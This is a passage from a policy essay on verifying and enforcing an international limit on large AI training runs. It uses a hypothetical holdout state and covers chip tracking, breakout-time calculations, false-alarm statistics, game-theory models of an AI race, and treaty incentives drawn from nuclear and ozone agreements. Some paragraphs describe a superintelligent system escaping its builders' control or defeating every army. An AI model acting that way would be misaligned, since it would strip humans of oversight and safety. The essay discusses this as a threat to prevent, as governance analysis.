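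There are other clues besides chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) suggests asking the suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) suggests using customs data to follow key components across borders. These records can show that H has bought the means to train a large model, often months before it could start, but not what it plans to train.

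Smuggling leaves gaps in the records of who holds advanced chips. Gregory Allen, a technology-policy researcher, told Congress in 2025 that journalists had interviewed members of eight networks smuggling H100 chips, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. At about $31,000 a chip, $100 million buys about 3,200 H100s, which could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in nine days.

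### Intercepts and defectors

Intercepted communications could reveal what H's government intends, which photographs and invoices cannot. They are less useful for spotting the training run, because the heavy traffic between chips stays inside the building. Agencies would do better to listen to officials and follow money and recruitment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests using financial intelligence to look for chip rentals and hiring.

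An engineer who has worked on the project could say what the chips are for, who ordered the work and how far it has gone. Scher recommends offering such people secure channels, rewards, and asylum that extends to their families. He cites as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But a large reward or a visa also attracts people with invented stories, and the coalition may have no way to check their claims inside H.

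### Algorithms and small clusters

Better algorithms are even harder to detect than a small data centre. Scher cites an investigation of the new techniques behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. It found that researchers had developed about half of these techniques with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, an amount Scher calls "effectively undetectable". Such work may produce a few pages of code, which a researcher can email abroad or remember.

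A state would still struggle to reach the frontier unseen. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important only show their value at scale, so an ambitious programme will eventually need a big cluster. It will also need researchers with rare expertise. Scher guesses that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers in the world are relevant to frontier AI, few enough for intelligence agencies to notice if several dozen moved to State H. That clue will become less useful as AI systems take over more of the research, since H could copy a capable system instead of recruiting people. Barnett and Scher think AI projects are probably visible today because they need many thousands of chips, but they likewise warn that this could change.

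### State H's breakout time

Breakout time is the time a state needs, once it decides to go ahead, to complete the forbidden thing. Suppose State H has installed its chips and prepared its data and software, so that only the computation remains. Then

breakout time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of its top speed that a chip achieves in real training. At 10^15 FLOP per second and 40 per cent utilisation, 50,000 chips perform 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. They reach 10^24 FLOP in 50,000 seconds, or about 14 hours, and 10^26 in about 58 days. The same formula gives the times for smaller clusters.

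| H100s | Approximate power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50 megawatts | 14 hours | 58 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | 9.5 months | 79 years |
| 16 | 16 kilowatts | 5 years | 495 years |

These times could be too long. According to Epoch AI, most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, a less precise format in which an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 FLOP per second. That would cut State H's times to about 7 hours and 29 days. But real projects lose weeks to failed runs and faulty code, and a state that still had to build its data centre would need months more.

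A cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the MIRI draft's limit in a month, and it would probably not be recognisable in satellite images. With all 50,000 chips, H could finish before the coalition had met to discuss it, and well before sanctions had any effect. The coalition therefore has to act on evidence of preparation, such as chip purchases, construction and recruitment, but a country building an ordinary data centre makes the same preparations. Acting early also makes it harder to argue legally that a threat is imminent.

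The 10^24 FLOP threshold is a legal limit, and crossing it would not by itself put the world in danger. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, so they chose a low limit out of caution. Dozens of models had passed it by mid-2025. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposals whose outright bans start at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. State H would need about 19 months to reach the highest of these. If an official announced that H was "14 hours from breakout", he would be right that H could cross the treaty's limit in that time, but most listeners would think he meant 14 hours from catastrophe.

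The time available to respond can also shrink while everyone waits. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a country six months behind a leader that has paused. At the start, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen position. After two years it would need less than six months, because it would have far more computing power. The numbers are illustrative, and Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. State H can't make chips, so its breakout time depends more on what it can buy and on better algorithms. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, a model that takes H 58 days to train now would take about 19 days next year.

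### False alarms

Suppose the coalition's intelligence agencies have a list of 1,000 suspected sites, and 5 per cent of them are secret AI projects. The agencies use a test that catches 90 per cent of the real projects and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other sites. It will flag 45 of the 50 real projects, but also 95 of the 950 other sites, so only about 32 per cent of the 140 flagged sites will be real projects. If the coalition bombed every flagged site, about two-thirds of its targets would not be secret AI projects.

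A second source with the same accuracy greatly changes the chance that a flagged site is real, provided that its mistakes are independent of the first source's. If the agencies use it to check the 140 flagged sites, it will flag about 40 of the real ones and 9 or 10 of the innocent ones. A site that both sources flag has about an 81 per cent chance of being real, and one that three independent sources flag has a chance of more than 97 per cent. But if the coalition requires two flags, it will miss 9 or 10 of the 50 real projects instead of 5. If the second source clears a site that the first had flagged, the chance that it is real falls back to 5 per cent.

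Sources are often less independent than they look. Satellite images can make a video-streaming company's data centre look like an AI project, and the building's electricity use can mislead for the same reason. Suppose that the second source wrongly flags half of the sites that the first wrongly flagged. Then a site flagged by both is real only 46 per cent of the time. An invoice and the testimony of a defector who has never seen it would be a better combination than two kinds of image, because they are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

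A flagged building is less likely to hold a secret project when the agencies have many buildings to test. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low. If the agencies tested 1,000 such buildings to find a single secret project, a flagged building would have less than a 1 per cent chance of containing it. A second independent flag would raise that to only about 7.5 per cent. The agencies therefore need some other reason to suspect a site before they test it, such as a missing shipment of chips.

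Nobody knows the true probability of detecting covert AI work. For covert nuclear work, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) puts the probability of detection by the International Atomic Energy Agency's assessments at about 90 per cent. It counts four secret nuclear efforts that came to light after 1991, including a Syrian reactor. The rate is hard to check because nobody knows how many programmes are still secret.

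### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States, Britain and their allies invaded the following March. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country afterwards, reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. It found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, only some old munitions. In 2005 a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

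Much of the evidence for biological weapons came from one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, who had given German intelligence a made-up account of mobile laboratories. American intelligence circulated about a hundred reports based on his claims, so one unreliable witness looked like a large body of evidence. American officers had not been able to question him properly themselves.

The Silberman-Robb commission found problems with the physical evidence too. Analysts had seen more tanker trucks at suspected Iraqi chemical sites and inferred that production was rising, but they may have seen more trucks only because satellites were photographing the sites more often. The CIA also thought Iraq had bought aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. Specialists at the US Energy Department thought the tubes were poorly suited to that and more likely intended for rockets, and the commission agreed with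 them. A coalition limiting AI would face the same problem with chips, since it couldn't tell from a purchase order what the buyer would train.

Lord Butler's official British review, published in July 2004, found that the government's public dossier had left out warnings about how thin the intelligence was. Butler also thought analysts had overreacted to earlier errors. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors had discovered a large Iraqi effort to enrich uranium that Western agencies had missed, and the analysts did not want to be fooled again. Panda argues that the worse the possible consequences of a technology, the harder governments find it to ignore the worst case. If officials believed a missed AI project could kill everyone, they would be under even more pressure to treat a weak suspicion as a fact.

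UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out about 700 inspections before the war. They found no active weapons programme, but the US and British governments suspected that Iraq was hiding one. Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its old stock in 1991 and kept poor records, so it could not easily prove that the weapons were gone. According to the Iraq Survey Group, Saddam Hussein also wanted Iran to think that he might still have them. State H might similarly exaggerate its AI programme to impress a rival, and the coalition might believe it.

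### Proving that something is absent

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) illustrates this difficulty with the negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union in early 1963 over a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the treaty needed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the Americans wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not the results of a calculation. The treaty the two governments signed that year left out underground tests.

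Daley thinks AI monitoring could fall into a vicious circle. An inspector who checks how a cluster is used may also learn how a laboratory trains its models, or which buildings are used for military work. The inspected state therefore restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement cite this doubt to demand more access, which makes the state more worried about spying. Better analytical tools don't necessarily help, because they can extract more secrets from the same data.

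He is writing about an agreement between the United States and China in which both want warning of large training runs. A holdout has promised no access at all, but by the same argument it could still have an innocent reason to turn inspectors away. Its refusal is therefore weaker evidence of a secret project than it seems. Suppose every government with a secret project would refuse an inspection, and half of the innocent ones would too. A refusal would then raise the chance that a flagged site is real from 32 per cent to only about 49 per cent.

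Daley accepts that governments cannot be certain a state has no secret training run ("We will not prove the negative"). He proposes that they agree on how large a secret run they need to detect, how reliably and how quickly, and have experts whom both sides trust test whether the methods can do it. Speed is essential because the coalition gets no warning if it discovers a run after the state has trained and copied the model. Daley also wants monitoring that can confirm compliance while revealing as little else as possible, though nobody has shown that this would work against a determined government. If it did, State H could let the coalition check its data centre without exposing its military and commercial secrets, but it would still need a reason to agree.

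## Persuading and rewarding states that hesitate

State H's government might stay out because it doubts that AI is dangerous, wants what advanced AI could bring, fears that a rival will cheat, or resents the terms. A coalition has to work out which reason matters most, or it will make the wrong offer. For example, strict inspections of every country would reassure a government that fears its rivals but annoy one that doubts the danger.

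Doubt about superintelligence may be common. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, policymakers with no concrete evidence of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Money does little to change that opinion, but evidence might, especially if H's own scientists helped produce it. Joint safety research is therefore a sensible first offer.

A government that wants the technology's benefits needs another way to get them, and one that fears its rivals needs proof that they have stopped. Rewards are less likely to win over a government that resents unequal treatment. India refused to join the NPT partly because the treaty let only five states keep nuclear weapons. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, called this "nuclear apartheid". State H could make the same complaint about an AI treaty run by a two-member council, and the remedy would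 be to give it a vote.

Most governments will have several reasons for hesitating, and may not admit to the main one. H's generals may fear a neighbour while its finance ministry wants cheap computing, and a government that mainly wants money can claim to be acting out of fear.

### Two games

Game theorists distinguish a state that races because it prefers to from one that races only because it expects others to. The first kind is in a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the nuclear arms race as an example. A state loses 1 point by building a bomb, but can take 2 points from the other state if it has the only one. A state that builds alone therefore gains 1 point overall while the other loses 2, and if both build, each loses 1.

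| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If state B holds back, state A gains 1 by building. If B builds, A loses 1 if it also builds and 2 if it holds back. So A builds whatever B does, B reasons the same way, and both end up worse off than if neither had built. Trust doesn't help, because a state would still build even if it were certain its rival would hold back. A coalition has to change the payoffs with rewards or penalties.

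The other game is the stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, and any one of them may run off after a hare. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use these payoffs for a race to superintelligence:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their paper prints the two unequal cells the other way round, but only this order gives the game they describe.) Now A does best by copying B. If both expect restraint, neither has a reason to break it, and if both expect a race, they race. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that B will hold back too. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 points, A would need to think the chance was at least one in two.

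### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue against American advocates of a crash programme to build superintelligence, modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project. These advocates assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that rival governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they imply a race would be disastrous even for the leading state.

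A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have good reason to attack the leading state's data centres before that state finished building superintelligence. If the leading state did finish, it would own a system able to defeat every army on Earth, including its own, and the race would have left it little time to learn how to control that system. Even a perfectly obedient system would enable the few people in charge of it to carry out a coup. A government that understood this would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would race only if it expected someone else to.

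They see the race as a problem of trust, which governments could largely solve by understanding the danger and checking on one another. The checks could work even if they were far from perfect, because governments would gain so much more from mutual restraint than from a race. They also think coalitions would seldom need the air strikes that Yudkowsky had in mind, since the prospect of war would deter most governments.

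In one of their examples, inspections determine whether the United States builds superintelligence. Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds it, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If Washington considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, it will build, unless inspections cut the chance of China building to 5 per cent.

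It is not clear that China is racing to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI-policy researcher, who concludes that the story that China is racing was created and promoted almost entirely by people and companies linked to the United States. If he is right, American officials who repeat the story could persuade Beijing to start racing.

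### Leaders who disagree about the odds

Whether a government is in a stag hunt depends on its own estimates of how dangerous superintelligence is and how much winning is worth. In the LessWrong essay's test, q is the chance that a state that builds superintelligence loses control of it, and the resulting catastrophe is D times as bad as winning is good. If others hold back, the state expects to gain (1 − q) − qD by building alone. It is in a prisoner's dilemma if this value is positive and a stag hunt if it is negative. The threshold is q = 1/(1 + D), which is 10 per cent if D is 9 and 1 per cent if D is 99.

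A leader who sets D at 9 and the danger at 1 per cent expects to gain 0.9 by racing alone, nearly as much as from a certain win. Proof that his rivals have stopped only makes the race look easier. The coalition's leaders may put the danger at 20 per cent and believe that everyone is in a stag hunt, while his estimate puts him in a different game. The median AI researcher's estimate is 5 or 10 per cent. A government with the same D would be in a prisoner's dilemma at 5 per cent and on the border with a stag hunt at 10. One of the essay's readers added that a leader might hope superintelligence would save him from ageing, which could make the prize enormous to him. The essay's author doubted that government leaders think this way yet.

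The worse a state thinks it would be to lose the race, the more it needs to trust its rival before holding back, although the game it is in stays the same. Suppose the danger is 20 per cent and D is 9. In the essay's model, a state that thinks losing is as bad as winning is good should hold back if it is at least 44 per cent confident that its rival will. If it thinks losing is as bad as extinction, it needs to be 80 per cent confident. Katzke and Futerman assume that states regard domination by an adversary as a worst case, which implies a need for better verification than they suggest.

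Countries that are behind have a further reason to gamble. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a laggard who can each pause or race, and assumes that a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the winner takes everything and the leader would win nine times in ten if both made the same choice. At the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty the paper illustrates, its formulas imply that the leader will pause, whatever the laggard does, once it considers a catastrophe about as bad as winning is good. Because the laggard will almost certainly lose if it pauses, it gives up little by racing, and it keeps racing until it considers a catastrophe 3.7 times as bad as winning is good.

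The model comes from an unreviewed preprint and covers only two states and a single decision, but State H is much more like its laggard than its leader. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a compatible result, finding that two equal countries are more likely to speed up when they think the advantage of being first exceeds the risk. Shared understanding could therefore make force largely unnecessary only if leaders came to agree that the danger is fairly high, and otherwise the coalition has to make restraint worthwhile for them.

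### What a coalition can offer

The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work. H's hospitals could then develop diagnostic software on monitored chips without the government owning any. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes a similar "club approach", in which only states that follow the rules can obtain the most advanced chips. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests an international body that would develop or acquire safe AI systems and share them with members.

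Sharing the benefits could persuade a laggard to stop racing even if it hasn't changed its mind about the danger. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard that would get nothing if it lost stops racing once it considers a catastrophe 3.7 times as bad as winning is good. If the loser received 30 per cent of the winner's benefits, that threshold would fall to 2.3. But the promise has to be specific. Miotti's draft treaty only calls for parties to work in good faith towards spreading the benefits of safe AI, which is too vague for a government to budget for.

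A coalition could also buy State H's chips. At about $31,000 each, 50,000 H100s would cost roughly $1.6 billion. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts five American companies' expected capital spending in 2026 at more than $700 billion, much of it for AI. At that rate, they would spend $1.6 billion in less than a day. H would ask for more if it expected the chips to make it rich or powerful.

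Poorer members would need technical help and money to monitor their own chips. The MIRI team wants wealthy parties to share these costs, and the founders to do much of the early monitoring, when it is most expensive. Gan's model of a pause between two rivals supports this approach. Each rival gains by cheating secretly, so the agreement lasts only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from the pause. In his illustrative example, the agreement lasts 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost means the rivals never have a workable agreement.

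None of this reassures a government that fears attack. Such a government needs a security guarantee, which is a promise that others will defend it. South Korea was secretly working towards a bomb when it ratified the NPT in 1975, under heavy American pressure. It could stop safely because it had an alliance with the United States, which still stations some 28,500 troops there. An attack on South Korea would probably kill some of them, which makes the American promise easier to believe than a signed promise alone.

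### The nuclear bargain

The NPT is the best-known attempt to trade restraint for benefits. In return for states renouncing the bomb and accepting inspections, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to exchange it as fully as possible, and Article VI obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but sixty years later only nine did. The treaty is only part of the reason, since alliances, costs and American pressure also discouraged states from building weapons.

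The promise of civilian nuclear technology may even have helped some states develop weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes. Supervised computing is safer in this respect because a coalition that keeps the chips in its own data centres can cut off a customer in minutes, whereas Canada could not take its reactor back.

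Progress on disarmament was slower. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,000 in 2025, and all five recognised nuclear states still had some. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, largely out of frustration with this slow progress. If the founders of an AI coalition kept training larger models while they asked State H to stop, they would cause the same resentment, and H would have good reason to doubt the danger was real.

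### Paying for the ozone layer

Offers of money worked better under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. China and India, which together had more than a third of the world's people, stayed out at first. They argued that rich countries had caused most of the damage and should pay for the substitutes. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a Multilateral Fund with $160 million for its first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

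The Fund pays the agreed extra cost of switching to safer chemicals, such as new equipment for a refrigerator factory. Its executive committee has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones. If they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds majority overall and a majority of each group, which gives poorer countries a real say as well as money. The Fund has since spent several billion dollars, and donors agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Every UN member state has joined the Protocol, and the parties have phased out almost all of the original chemicals.

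The Montreal Protocol also banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries outside it, so money was only part of the reason to join. The bargain was easier than one over AI because companies were already developing substitutes that cooled a refrigerator about as well. A government that expects superintelligence to make it supreme would find monitored access to today's AI a poor substitute. The Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, but an AI coalition could hardly offer the same delay to a state that can finish a forbidden training run in 14 hours.

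### Libya gives up its weapons

In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. Libya had ordered parts for 10,000 uranium-enrichment centrifuges from a Pakistani-led smuggling network but had assembled very few. The Americans flew out about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents in January 2004, including designs for a bomb, and shipped more than 1,000 tonnes of material in March. Libya also declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas and crushed more than 3,000 empty chemical bombs.

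In exchange, the United States lifted most of its trade restrictions during 2004 and restored full diplomatic relations in 2006. Observers disagree about what persuaded Gaddafi. He was under sanctions, he had just watched the invasion of Iraq, and in October 2003 the Americans and their allies had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock concluded that threats alone had not worked. They considered it crucial that Washington stopped seeking to overthrow Gaddafi and made clear that he would benefit from changing his policy.

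### Promises that failed

Gaddafi stayed in power for less than eight years after the deal. When he tried to crush an uprising in 2011, the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians, NATO members bombed his army, and rebels killed him in October. North Korea's foreign ministry had already described Libya's disarmament in March as a trick to weaken the country before an invasion.

Gaddafi's overthrow is weaker evidence against disarming than it may seem, because Libya was years from a working bomb, nobody was planning the uprising when the deal was made, and Gaddafi had received no promise of help against his own people. But a leader who wants to survive will notice that the states that rewarded Gaddafi for disarming later helped to overthrow him.

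Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads when the Soviet Union broke up. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Ukraine sent the last warheads to Russia in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

Ukraine gave up an arsenal it could not use, because Moscow controlled the launch codes. American negotiators insisted on offering "assurances" rather than a guarantee in return because they did not want a duty to defend Ukraine. The Budapest Memorandum did commit its signatories to seek help from the Security Council if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons, but Russia has a veto there.

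An AI coalition would find it just as hard to make its promises believable, because it would have less reason to keep them once State H had surrendered its chips. Access to computing is especially easy to withdraw. Brookings recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to block foreigners from two of its models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. A hospital in State H that relied on one of these models would have lost it overnight, even though H had done nothing wrong.

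The two sides can reduce the risk by exchanging a little at a time. H could hand over 5,000 chips in each of ten shipments and receive a tenth of the money each time, so neither side would risk more than one instalment. Before the last shipment, H would still have enough chips to reach 10^24 FLOP in about six days, which gives the coalition a reason to keep its word until the end. After that, the coalition would have less reason to continue any benefits promised for later years. H might therefore want its chips stored in a neutral country that would return them if the coalition broke its promises, but H could then use the returned chips for a forbidden training run.

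### Do rewards encourage holding out?

If a coalition pays reluctant states, a willing state may pretend to be reluctant, or even start a dangerous programme in order to be paid to stop it. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea two nuclear reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year if it froze its plutonium programme, although North Korea had already promised under the NPT not to build a bomb. The deal collapsed in 2002. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers exempted India, still outside the NPT, from their rules so that it could buy civilian reactors and fuel while keeping its weapons. Countries that had given up the bomb to qualify for such trade then had reason to doubt that they had needed to.

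A scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, provides stronger evidence. It paid factories in developing countries to destroy HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and by-product of making refrigerants. In a 2007 article in *Nature*, Michael Wara estimated that the scheme's credits could be worth €4.7 billion, while the equipment to destroy the gas would cost less than €100 million. Factories could earn more from destroying the waste than from selling the refrigerant, so they had a reason to produce more waste.

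Defenders of the Multilateral Fund can reply that how a reward is designed matters more than whether there is one. The Fund pays countries' actual costs under common rules, so a country gains little by exaggerating its reluctance. It also does not pay to convert factories that began making or using the original chemicals after 25 July 1995, which removed the incentive to build a factory just to collect the subsidy. An AI coalition could set a similar date and pay nothing for chips bought after it, using sales records to tell which ones qualified. It could also lower the price it offers each year, so that State H would lose money by waiting.

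The Fund could safely enforce its cut-off date because one more factory would not have destroyed the ozone layer. A coalition that thinks a single training run could kill everyone will be tempted to pay even for purchases made after its cut-off date. If State H's leaders realise this, they will wait for a better offer unless the coalition can penalise delay in some other way.

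## Trade rules that make staying outside costly

A coalition can penalise delay in joining a treaty by writing trade restrictions into it that apply automatically to every country outside. Governments impose sanctions, by contrast, on one offender after agreeing that it has done something wrong. An automatic rule needs no accusation and very little intelligence gathering, because customs officers would only have to check whether State H had joined, not what it was doing with its 50,000 chips.

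### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

Besides paying poorer countries, the Montreal Protocol cut off trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that didn't join. Without this ban, a manufacturer could have moved its factory to a country outside the treaty and shipped the chemicals back. The protocol came into force in January 1989 and at first covered five CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, and three halons, used in fire extinguishers.

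Article 4 introduced the ban in stages. From January 1990, no party could import the chemicals from a non-party. The rules on exports were weaker at first. Under the 1987 version of the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, only developing countries had to stop exporting to non-parties, from January 1993. Richer parties could keep exporting, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their consumption, which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports. If a British company sold 1,000 tonnes of CFCs to a non-party, they would count against Britain's own limit. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that this gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join. Later amendments banned exports to non-parties.

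The next stage covered products containing the chemicals. The parties listed six categories, including refrigerators, car air conditioners and fire extinguishers, and had until May 1993 to ban imports of them from non-parties. They also considered banning imports of products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. An expert panel advised against this in 1993 because CFCs often left no detectable trace, and the parties dropped the idea.

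Under the Montreal Protocol, a country that obeys the limits and reports its data can keep trading without joining if the parties confirm that it complies, as they did for Colombia in 1992. But under UNEP's current text, a member that hasn't accepted the limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol but only 72 had ratified its 1992 amendment, so the trade ban still gave many members a reason to accept new limits.

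It is hard to say how much the trade ban contributed to the Protocol's universal membership. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, noted that the parties had used several measures at once to attract members. But the economist Scott Barrett, in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), calls the ban the main incentive and says the parties never had to impose it because the threat was enough.

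That is slightly too simple, since the import ban was already in force when China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and both also expected money. South Korea, which exported large numbers of cars and refrigerators, is a better test. It joined in February 1992, three months before the list of restricted products took effect. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that its government was worried about exports.

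Barrett thinks countries believed the threat because the ban stopped production from moving abroad, so the parties would gain by carrying it out. Apart from trade, he says it helped that ozone loss harmed every country, largely through skin cancer, and that replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap.

### Chemicals that can become weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, restricts trade with non-parties according to how dangerous a chemical is and how widely industry uses it. Rautenbach and Kumar describe three lists of chemicals in *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

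| List | Example | Trade with non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in dyeing textiles | Banned since 29 April 2000, except in some consumer goods and low-concentration products |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in making plastics | Exports allowed if the buyer's government certifies the quantity, use and final users, and promises not to pass the chemicals on |

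For the first three years, exporters could still sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-parties under a similar certificate. This gave governments time to join before their factories lost supplies.

Rautenbach and Kumar, who work for the treaty's inspectorate, say the trade rules helped to attract its 193 parties, but they give no examples. The effect seems to have been limited, judging by the countries that stayed outside. Israel has signed but not ratified, while Egypt and North Korea have done neither. Egypt has long linked its refusal to Israel's nuclear arsenal, so a shortage of textile chemicals is unlikely to persuade it to join. Syria stayed outside for 13 years after the Schedule 2 ban began, and joined in 2013 only when the United States was threatening to attack it.

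A ban also depends on accurate records. One party's declared exports of these chemicals often don't match another's declared imports, sometimes because someone made a clerical error or a shipment left in December and arrived in January. An AI coalition that tracked chips would probably have the same problem.

### How large the penalty has to be

Barrett warns that threats of harsher trade restrictions are usually less credible. A complete embargo would hurt State H more than a small tariff, but it would also cost the coalition's own companies more, so H would have better reason to doubt that the coalition would impose it.

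A threat works best when the country making it would be happy to carry it out. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, which the World Trade Organization (WTO) found illegal. The European Union prepared to retaliate with tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state in the coming presidential election. President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

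The coalition must also be large enough for its trade restrictions to give outsiders a strong reason to join. Three small countries that refuse to trade with everyone else mostly hurt themselves. Many treaties therefore have a minimum-participation clause, which keeps the treaty from taking effect until enough countries have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications, from countries that accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled, so no country risked joining a tiny group cut off from most of the market.

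After that point, each new member increases the pressure on the rest. The Institute of Directors' *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* credits this feedback for the success of the Montreal Protocol and of MARPOL, a treaty on pollution from ships whose standards now apply to more than 99 per cent of oil shipments. But a minimum-participation clause does little without a penalty. The Kyoto Protocol also had such a clause, and Barrett found that the protocol had hardly changed what countries did.

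In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the American economist William Nordhaus estimated how large a penalty a climate treaty would need. He divided the world into 15 regions and simulated a club whose members set a minimum price on carbon emissions and put the same tariff on all imports from outsiders. With no tariff, no region joined. At a carbon price of $25 a tonne, a tariff of 2 per cent was enough to bring in practically every region. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5 per cent to achieve 90 per cent of the possible benefits. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a tariff of 10 per cent.

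His figures for the United States show why a small tariff can be enough. Suppose the other rich countries have joined and the carbon price is $25. Without a tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year worse off inside the club, because it pays for cuts that mostly benefit others. With a 4 per cent tariff, it loses $15.6 billion a year in trade if it stays out, and gains $36.7 billion from taxing imports from the remaining outsiders if it joins. Joining then leaves it $44.1 billion a year better off than staying out.

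The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because joining becomes much more expensive, while the tariff costs an outsider no more than before. Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. He left out damage that becomes catastrophic past some threshold, which he thought could make a coalition unstable. This omission seriously limits how well his results apply to superintelligence.

He also left payments between members out of the model, because they give members a reason to defect. If three countries share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The Montreal Protocol's common rules for payments made such deals harder.

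### State H's tipping point

Suppose that complete exclusion from trade would cost State H 5 per cent of its GDP, and that exclusion by part of the world would cost it a proportionate amount. If staying outside is worth 3 per cent of GDP to H, it joins once

5% × the coalition's share of H's trade ≥ 3%,

which means a share of at least 60 per cent.

The middle-powers proposal would take effect once its members accounted for 20 per cent of world GDP. If H trades with each country in proportion to that country's GDP, a coalition of that size can cost H only 1 per cent of its GDP, a third of what it gains by staying out. Even a coalition of every country except the United States and China would account for only about 57 per cent of world GDP, not quite enough to outweigh that gain. On these numbers, H would not join unless the United States or China did.

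A small coalition can still grow if other countries gain less from staying outside. In the invented world below, every country faces the same 5 per cent cost as H, which is too small to affect the totals.

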